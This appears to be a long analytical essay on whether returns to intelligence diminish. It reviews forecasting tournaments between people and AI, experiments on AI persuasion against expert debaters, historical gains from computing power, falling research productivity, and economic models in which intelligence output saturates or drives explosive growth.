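The division between the two kinds of task is less clear than it looks in the table. Roberts and colleagues used code to represent reasoning, but a programmer also has to know the names of functions and the quirks of particular languages. When they counted only tasks in Python, a very common language, code differed from factual questions even more. They suggest that their small models hadn't been trained on enough code in the rarer languages to learn general rules, and so stored what they learned more like separate facts. If so, the same kind of task can need more or less stored detail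 depending on how much the model has already learned.

Labels on individual questions are also unreliable for predicting how much thinking will help. About 10% of the questions in one of Gekhman's test sets were labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. Thinking didn't clearly help more on these than on the simple ones, but with so few labelled questions, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

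Professional work usually needs both facts and reasoning. Suppose a lawyer's question depends on five facts, a model has a 90% chance of knowing each, and it reasons correctly from them 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, it answers correctly 0.9⁵ × 0.8 ≈ 47% of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise this to 59%, perfect knowledge to 80%, and both together to 100%.

In this example, improving knowledge helps more, even though the model is more reliable on any single fact than in its reasoning. If the question depended on only one fact, perfect reasoning would help more, raising accuracy from 72% to 90%, while perfect knowledge would raise it only to 80%. An employer choosing between a better database and a model that reasons better would therefore need to know how many separate facts a typical case requires, which neither kind of test measures.

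## Forecasting and persuasion: tests of people and of AI

A lawyer with perfect knowledge and reasoning would get every question in that example right, but an election forecaster with both would still sometimes be wrong, because part of what decides an election happens after she makes her forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a prediction about AI on this kind of error.

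### The claim that people are near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where speed matters, but they think few real tasks need fast serial calculation. They argue that many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, have a high irreducible error and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

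The prediction about who wins is easier to test than the reason behind it. A clear win for AI would refute both, but a tie would not show whether people and AI were near the limit or had both stopped improving well below it.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to expect people to be close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They count training, data and tools as part of human ability, so their argument doesn't depend on the biology of the brain. They also think the irreducible error can change, since better polls would lower it. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with modest tools can make forecasts nearly as good as the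 available data allow.

### More information and human judgement

Psychologists have long known that extra information can improve human judgement very little. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

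| Information so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood added | 23% | 39% |
| School and college years added | 28% | 46% |
| Army service and later life added | 28% | 53% |

Guessing would have given an accuracy of 20%. The later instalments raised confidence by 20 points and accuracy by about 2, and the gain in accuracy could be luck. We can't tell from Oskamp's figures whether a better reader would have scored higher, because the story may not have contained the answers. But the judges were at fault for their excess confidence, since they could have reported 28% if they had recognised how little they knew. An overconfident judge, like the overconfident oil company, acts on information that he would do better to ignore.

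Paul Slovic reported a similar result for eight experienced horse-race handicappers in *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy* (1973). From a list of 88 facts about a horse and its record, each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted. He then predicted the results of 40 past races with each amount. The handicappers picked the winner about 17% of the time with either five or forty facts, when guessing would have given 10%. Their confidence rose from roughly 19% with five facts to more than 30% with forty.

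Since each handicapper chose his most useful facts first, the later ones were bound to add less, but apparently they could still have helped. The betting public's favourite wins about a third of American races, although bettors, unlike Slovic's handicappers, know which horses are running. In 1994 the professional gambler William Benter described a statistical model that weighed many facts about each horse and, when combined with the public odds, predicted Hong Kong races better than the odds alone. The handicappers therefore probably stopped improving because they couldn't combine forty facts as well as a formula can.

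For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 political forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Specialists were hardly better on their own subjects than experts from other fields. Students who had read only short briefings did clearly worse than either group, so some knowledge helped. But Tetlock concluded that its returns diminish "disconcertingly quickly". Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, did at least as well as the experts, so more accurate forecasts were possible from the same history.

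In tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that about an hour of training in probability made people's forecasts more accurate, and so did working in teams. They called the best 2% or so "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So the early flattening that Tetlock had found in 2005 applied to the experts he tested rather than to forecasters in general.

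### Predicting the course of a life

The Fragile Families Challenge is better evidence for a limit that doesn't depend on one group of people or one method. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The 160 teams received these data and six age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the others. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

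The organisers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average. A simple formula using four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well as the best machine-learning methods.

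The teams used many different methods but mostly made large errors on the same families, which suggests that the errors came from limits of the data rather than from a mistake all 160 teams shared. No team knew what had happened after the child's ninth birthday, and about 2,100 families are too few for a program to learn weak patterns among 13,000 variables. Records of a million families might improve the predictions, even if lives were no more predictable.

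Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They concluded that some of the prediction error came from events that changed a child's life but happened after the last survey or were never asked about, and some came from learning from too few cases. An interviewer who asks the right question can reduce the first kind of error.

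### How forecasting tournaments keep score

In a forecasting tournament, people or programs give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Researchers often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the same squared error that meteorologists use. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs several tournaments a year, also uses a *peer score*, which compares each forecaster with the others:

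peer score = 100 × average over the others of [ln(p) − ln(q)],

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and *q* is the probability another forecaster gave to it. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and all of her rivals say 60%. If the event happens, she gets 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't, she loses about 69. When 80% is the true chance, she gains 9.2 points on average.

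If her rivals improve to 75%, she gains only 0.7 points on average from the same forecast. A high peer score can therefore come from excellent forecasts or from rivals' poor ones, so it doesn't measure how close a forecaster is to perfect.

### AI forecasters against people

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them search for news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites in the first two minutes and gave a 7% chance after five.

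Until mid-2026, the best human forecasters were still more accurate than AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, describes four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. The AI team lost each time, by 9 to 20 points per question, although one of the smaller margins could have been luck. A 20-point deficit is equivalent to giving a 50% probability to an outcome that the professionals gave 61%. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

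In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a test it runs. According to Epoch AI, half of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the other half from databases. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute compared the newest AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. The AI systems and the people answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for this statistically, and the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

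On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The contest used questions whose answers weren't yet known, so the winner can't have learned them from its training data. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests on past events, where it is hard to rule out that the AI had seen the outcomes in training.

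One season is still a small sample, and a cup also rewards diligence, since a forecaster who skips questions earns nothing on them. One developer estimated that his system lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and another 80 through a single mistake with units. In the spring 2026 cup, a simple AI forecaster that Metaculus ran came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the tournament successes are more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

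The improvement came from several inputs. The Metaculus review found that the choice of model mattered most in the early tournaments, and that newer models gained about 0.9 points a month. In autumn 2025, the best programs built around the same models added another 5 to 11 points per question. Prize-winning systems called a language model about 28 times per question and the others about 7 times, but the winners' developers may also have been better in other ways. Outside knowledge also seems essential, since removing one system's access to search in a live test made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (lower is better).

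These findings weaken the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for their prediction. Forecasters benefit from reading a great deal before a deadline, even if they may not need long chains of calculation. The forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A team of people could do that too, but perhaps not for every question.

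### Where the ceiling for forecasts might be

Even a large and lasting AI lead would only show that the ceiling on forecasting accuracy is above the best human level. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on ForecastBench's market questions in March 2026, and the best AI had 0.059. If the irreducible error on those questions is 0.035, the superforecasters could hardly improve, but if it is 0.010, a better forecaster could remove about three-quarters of their error. The scores fit both cases because nobody can observe the true chance of an event that happens only once.

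Checking that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time doesn't settle this either. New information could still separate these events into more and less likely ones, as the imagined satellite data did for the days with a 70% chance of rain.

Forecasters can also be compared with market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price with each market question, so they could simply copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with those prices and found that none was reliably better after adjusting for the number of comparisons. One AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. Either the prices are close to the best accuracy possible, or people and machines have levelled off at similar accuracy.

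Some traders' profits suggest that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the betting exchange Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, a few will be extraordinarily lucky.

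Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 comparison of prediction markets with simple statistical models, thinks forecasting accuracy is close to its ceiling. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander answers that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for example with salary caps. In the sports data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 in Brier score, while professionals on Metaculus, which asks mostly about world events, beat it by about 0.13, so sport is a poor guide to how predictable politics is.

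Alexander then tries to guess the ceiling from three comparisons. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average probability that the best possible AI would give to events that a market of skilled forecasters put at 50% and that later happened.

| Assumed advantage of the best possible AI over the best people | AI's score | AI's forecast |
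|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' advantage over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as that of Samotsvety, an elite team, over earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the best chess programs' advantage over people | 85 | 62% |

None of these comparisons measures how predictable the world is, and Alexander calls some of the arithmetic guesswork. The range of scores mainly shows how uncertain the ceiling is, and also that an AI could rank far ahead and still move a 50% forecast by only a few points. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will pull far ahead of people instead of levelling off near them.

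Better evidence would come from many AI systems with different models and data. If they all stopped improving at the same level, and new data didn't help, that would resemble the result of the Fragile Families Challenge. Current systems are still improving, and some of their faults look easy to fix, such as not always being able to read web pages that people can.

### From single messages to conversations

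Researchers measure persuasion by how much people's opinions or actions change, because it can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast can be checked against an election result. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues first asked whether larger models are more persuasive. They had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages about ten American political issues. Among nearly 26,000 participants, they compared the opinions of those who had read a message with the opinions of those who hadn't.

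Returns to model size diminished sharply. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the difference came from whether a message was coherent and on topic, and once the researchers adjusted for that, they could no longer detect an effect of size. All the large models already wrote coherent messages, so a larger one could not improve in that respect.

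The experiment varied only the model and always used one short text, so it did not show that AI was close to the ceiling for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg's group varied other inputs, using 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single message from the same AI did. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

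By comparison, ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, differed by about 3.5 points. Returns to size were modest, as in the earlier experiment, but the limit on persuasion had changed.

### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments left open whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first reported in June 2026. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in agreement relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political.

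| Human persuaders | Effect of the human persuaders (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them how well each of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. The AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, with each group compared only with the AI in its own experiment. The debaters themselves improved so little that the change may have been due to chance.

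The researchers then held the AI to about the debaters' length and pace. Normally it replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

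Across all groups of people and AI systems, the effect on opinions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Between the slowed and the unrestricted AI, each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about 2.6 extra points. This is a correlation, and the restriction also changed the length and timing of the replies, so the claims may not be the whole cause. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Knowing more true facts may therefore matter less in this contest than being able to produce many plausible claims.

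When a conversation has a limited number of turns, an AI can use its speed to say more in each one. The people were already using most of the time they had, and even coaching didn't let them type three times as much. So their plateau came largely from the speed of writing, which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought irrelevant in most areas. People talk much faster than they type, so it is unknown whether the same would happen in speech. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, and they were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so a friend or a family doctor might do better.

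A final experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the people who had spoken to the AI no longer gave detectably more to the charity than those who had spoken to a canvasser. The AI's advantage would therefore be much less useful to a campaign seeking votes next year than to one that needs a decision today.

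The 2026 experiments didn't vary model size, so they don't contradict the first study's curve for it. The AI could answer objections, was told to use the strategy that had worked best before, and was compared with people instead of smaller models. A flat curve for one input shows that more of it won't help much while everything else stays the same. Here a different format and better instructions raised the result, and finding the upper limit would require varying every input, including those nobody has thought of yet.

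### What remains of the original claim

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest was narrower than their explanation for it, and nobody has properly tested the prediction. They dismissed an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. By that standard, a £1 donation doesn't count as acting against one's own interest either. A proper test would involve persuading people to accept serious harm or loss, which no ethics committee is likely to allow. But their more general idea, that trained people are close to the limit in persuasion, is wrong for short written conversations between strangers.

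Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still stands, though with less support than in 2025. AI has matched the best individuals on standard questions and may have passed some of them, but that isn't a meaningful lead. The prediction was especially about teams, and teams of professionals won all four of Metaculus's quarterly contests. The last of these used AI systems from mid-2025, so a new contest between teams would be more informative than another cup.

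The result would also depend on which tools the people may use. In one experiment with 991 participants, help from an AI based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The 2025 essay referred to "simple automated tools", but according to the later newsletter, progress in AI will often improve the human side too. If people may use the best AI forecaster, they can do at least as well as it does by copying its answer, so the prediction could hardly fail.

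People may also keep an advantage on less familiar kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Researchers consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions and were preparing a new test. Governments need such forecasts more than most others, because choosing a policy means comparing what would happen with and without it.

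## Records from industry and research, and the economic models built on them

### Fifty years of growing computing power

Forecasting tournaments rarely cover more than a few years, but weather services, oil companies and chess programmers have records going back decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records from five fields and fitted a line to each:

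result = a + b · log₁₀(computing power).

The slope *b* is the gain that went with ten times as much computing.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
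| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

The last column gives R², the same measure that the Fragile Families Challenge used.

In all five fields, each equal improvement required multiplying computing power. The average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the US weather service's computing power grew by about half every year, or roughly a hundred-millionfold in all. Part of the reason is that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and making the boxes half as large in each dimension takes about eight times as much computation. Progress was steady over time because computing kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow, or to become much more expensive, as computing prices fall more slowly.

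### How much of the gain came from computing

In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellite coverage or the equations in the models, would therefore fit the forecast errors almost as well, so a high R² is not enough to identify which of these improvements reduced the errors.

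The chess line has the same problem. It rises by about 73 Elo points per doubling of computing, close to what Houdini gained from its later doublings in Laskos's controlled matches. But Houdini's gains shrank with each doubling, while the historical line stays straight over a hundred-millionfold increase in computing, presumably because programmers were also improving the software. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, which IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach a few years later.

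BP's record shows how fragile such estimates can be. The regression attributes a gain of about 10 percentage points a year to the company's growing computing power and a loss of 14 points a year to the exhaustion of easy sites. Both trends were nearly steady, so a small change in the data could greatly change how much is attributed to each. Thompson and colleagues had also planned to study Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, but dropped them because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

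One way to reduce the problem is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether results improved more in periods when computing power grew more. Thompson and colleagues did this and found that the estimated gain in chess fell from 242 points to 93, with computing explaining only 3% of the variation. In weather, the relationship was statistically clear only for three-day forecasts, where the gain fell by about a third. The Go result held up better, with a gain of 209 points. The test is severe because it doesn't count delayed benefits, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

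Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation mainly on engineering practice. Before the US weather service buys a faster computer, it can run its model for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves. Companies have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such computers, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines had no effect. Both arguments are good evidence that computing helps, but neither shows that the estimated slope is the right size.

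An appendix to the paper describes a more controlled test for proteins, in which Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, applied more computing to the same proteins without changing its method. Ten times the computing raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the appendix's table, although the accompanying text gives 3% to 8%, which doesn't match. By either account, the gain on the hardest proteins was well below the 6.7 points in the historical record, so most of the historical gain probably came from better methods that also happened to use more computing.

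### What learned models did to the curves

Neural networks have since reduced the computing needed to produce an accurate weather forecast. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, whereas the physics-based model needs a supercomputer. The European forecasting centre began using its own learned model daily in 2025 and estimated that each forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one.

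GraphCast would lie far above Thompson's line because it makes better forecasts with much less computing per forecast. The line therefore described physical simulation rather than weather forecasting in general. GraphCast still depended on earlier computing, since it learned from a reconstruction of past weather that a physics-based model had produced, much as the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's searches. Forecasters did that computation once and can now reuse the results every day.

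The protein curve already includes a learned model, AlphaFold 2, as one of only five points. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 round of the field's regular contest. At a gain of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, the score would reach its maximum after another sixteenfold increase, so the line has to flatten soon however the science progresses. Researchers have moved on to harder problems, such as predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, where the old score can't measure progress.

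### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have a similar long record for research, in which the input is the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined

research productivity = growth rate of the result / effective number of researchers.

They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that spending on equipment counts as well.

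The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the beginning, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and medicines.

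For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. They found that since the 1930s the number of researchers had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had roughly halved. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

The same data show a steep annual decline in research productivity or a mild increase in difficulty per doubling, depending on the unit. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold over the period, which is twenty doublings. If the difficulty increased evenly, each doubling took only about 16% more researchers than the one before. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 50,000-fold.

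The economist Thomas Philippon raised this issue for whole economies in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that new ideas add a roughly constant amount to productivity each year, not a constant percentage. On this view, a falling percentage doesn't mean research is failing. But measuring growth in absolute amounts removes only part of the decline in research productivity. US productivity roughly tripled over the period, so the yearly addition grew somewhat, but the number of researchers grew 23-fold. The addition per researcher therefore still fell by more than a factor of ten.

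Other critics, including the writer Alexey Guzey, doubt that total factor productivity measures innovation at all, since it also changes for reasons unrelated to ideas. The chip and crop figures avoid that objection, but they omit some of what researchers in those industries work on, such as a chip's power consumption.

Even if research productivity did fall, the cause is unsettled. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, they may have to learn more before they can contribute, or they may increasingly duplicate one another's work. The record also covers the number of researchers, not how well or how fast each one thinks. Doubling the number of chemists is different from making each one twice as good at choosing experiments.

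### Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that economists should study the marginal returns to intelligence as they study the marginal returns to labour, land and capital. For any task, they would ask how much being smarter helps, how soon, and what else limits the result.

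He lists five limiting factors. Processes in the outside world take time, and cells and animals grow no faster when the experimenter is more intelligent. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than accelerators can test. Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic. People impose constraints through laws, habits and reluctance to change. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

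Amodei thinks only the last of these is fixed. He expects the others to limit even very capable AI at first, then gradually matter less as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might design an experiment that needs fewer animals, replace some of the animals with cells in a dish, or help build a better particle accelerator. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

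That is about a tenfold speed-up from systems he imagines as millions of copies working 10 to 100 times faster than people. So Amodei, one of the most optimistic writers on this subject, also expects strongly diminishing returns. His evidence for a factor as high as ten is that a small number of scientists made a large share of the major discoveries in biology, often more than one each. If talent explains this, more talent would help a lot. But early success also brings scientists money, staff and equipment, so talent alone may achieve less than this pattern suggests.

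### A model in which intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turned the idea of limiting factors into an economic model. They divide all production into *intelligence* output, which people or machines can produce remotely by processing information, and *physical* output, which needs a body, a machine or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought.

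A school needs a teacher in the room as well as good lesson plans, and better plans can't replace the teacher beyond some point. The simplest formula with this property is

Y = 2PI/(P + I),

where *P* is physical output, *I* is intelligence output and *Y* is the output of the whole economy. Suppose *P* stays at 1. Output is 1 when *I* is 1, 1.82 when *I* is 10, and 1.98 when *I* is 100. It never exceeds 2. The first ninefold addition to intelligence output raises total output by 82%, and all the intelligence in the world could add only another 10% to that. If *P* then doubled to 2 with *I* at 10, output would jump from 1.82 to 3.33.

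The formula is a special case of the one in the paper:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *τ* is the weight of physical output, and *ρ* determines how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 0.5, as in the example, and intelligence output becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical output, firms will raise the ratio of intelligence output to physical output by about 5%. Total output has a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, which makes the two kinds of output complements, but not if it is 1 or above.

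| Elasticity of substitution | Output at I = 10 | At I = 100 | At I = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 266 | None |

All rows assume equal weights and *P* = 1. With an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in intelligence output multiplies the economy's output by 266, because firms find ways to do without the physical part. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase doubles the economy's output. Kording and Marinescu think that much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts comes from unstated assumptions about this elasticity.

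The ceiling also depends on the weights. If physical output had a weight of 0.1 and the elasticity were still 0.5, the ceiling would be 10 instead of 2. The model therefore shows that complements lead to saturation, but we can't tell from the model alone whether the economy is near it.

### What evidence could fix the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, taken from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is more like physical output and labour more like intelligence. This is a loose analogy, since many factory workers do physical work and much factory equipment now processes information. The estimates also come from modest changes in relative prices, but a model of advanced AI has to apply them to changes of a thousandfold or more.

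The elasticity may not be constant. In Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording and Marinescu argue that substitution gets harder as it proceeds, because firms replace the easiest tasks first. But inventions can make it easier, as video calls did by turning many business trips into information processing. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technical progress may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

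Their other evidence is indirect. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computers improved enormously. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4%, or 1.4% averaged over the whole workforce. These small gains would fit with intelligence saturating, but also with firms adopting new tools slowly or the chatbots of the time not being very good.

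They also cite a long-running American study of children with IQs above 140, few of whom became famous. The study had tested and rejected two boys who later won Nobel prizes. These results are better evidence that IQ tests fail to measure something important than that more intelligence would be useless.

Kording and Marinescu also cite Bloom's work, and add that research productivity kept falling while scientists got better computers. They note one exception. Patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, so returns may diminish more slowly when researchers use machine intelligence to improve machine intelligence.

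Income shares could provide a more direct test. In the model, if each input earns its marginal product, intelligence work earns half of all income when *P* and *I* are equal. When *I* rises to 10, the share earned by intelligence work falls to 9% with an elasticity of 0.5 but rises to 76% with an elasticity of 2. If AI makes information processing abundant and the share of spending on it keeps growing, that would be evidence against strong complementarity. However, the share can also rise temporarily while firms are still learning to use a new technology.

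### Building more of the scarce input

The ceiling in the example exists only while *P* is fixed. In his Noahpinion essay answering Chollet, Noah Smith points out that societies can build more of what is scarce. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but AI workers are physical capital, so a country can produce more cognitive work by reinvesting part of its output in data centres. He compares this to suddenly being able to manufacture land in any city. He expects robots, which cheap batteries have made more practical, to do the same for physical tasks.

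In Kording and Marinescu's formula, doubling both *P* and *I* doubles output, whatever the elasticity. If intelligence is already abundant, total output grows as fast as physical output. If physical output grew at 3.4% a year, the average growth rate of America's capital stock in use since 1987, total output would double in about 21 years. If robots could build more robots and factories fast enough to double *P* every five years, total output would also double every five years. The economy would therefore keep growing after returns to intelligence saturated, at a rate limited by growth in robots, mines and power stations.

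Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will multiply so quickly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. The price of using a language model for a given task has recently halved about every six months. Smith doesn't expect output to "explode to infinity".

AI could also get more out of existing equipment. Smith imagines a rare-earth refinery whose workers wear smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do. An AI system uses these records and readings from sensors around the plant to suggest small changes. Most fail, but the ones that work let the refinery produce more from the same machines. Kording and Marinescu would say that such gains run out once the machines reach their physical limits, but few plants are likely to be at those limits now.

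In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of reinvestment with research. In their model, a discovery in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to infinite output within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so something the simulation leaves out would eventually have to stop the process.

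### Do experiments limit AI research?

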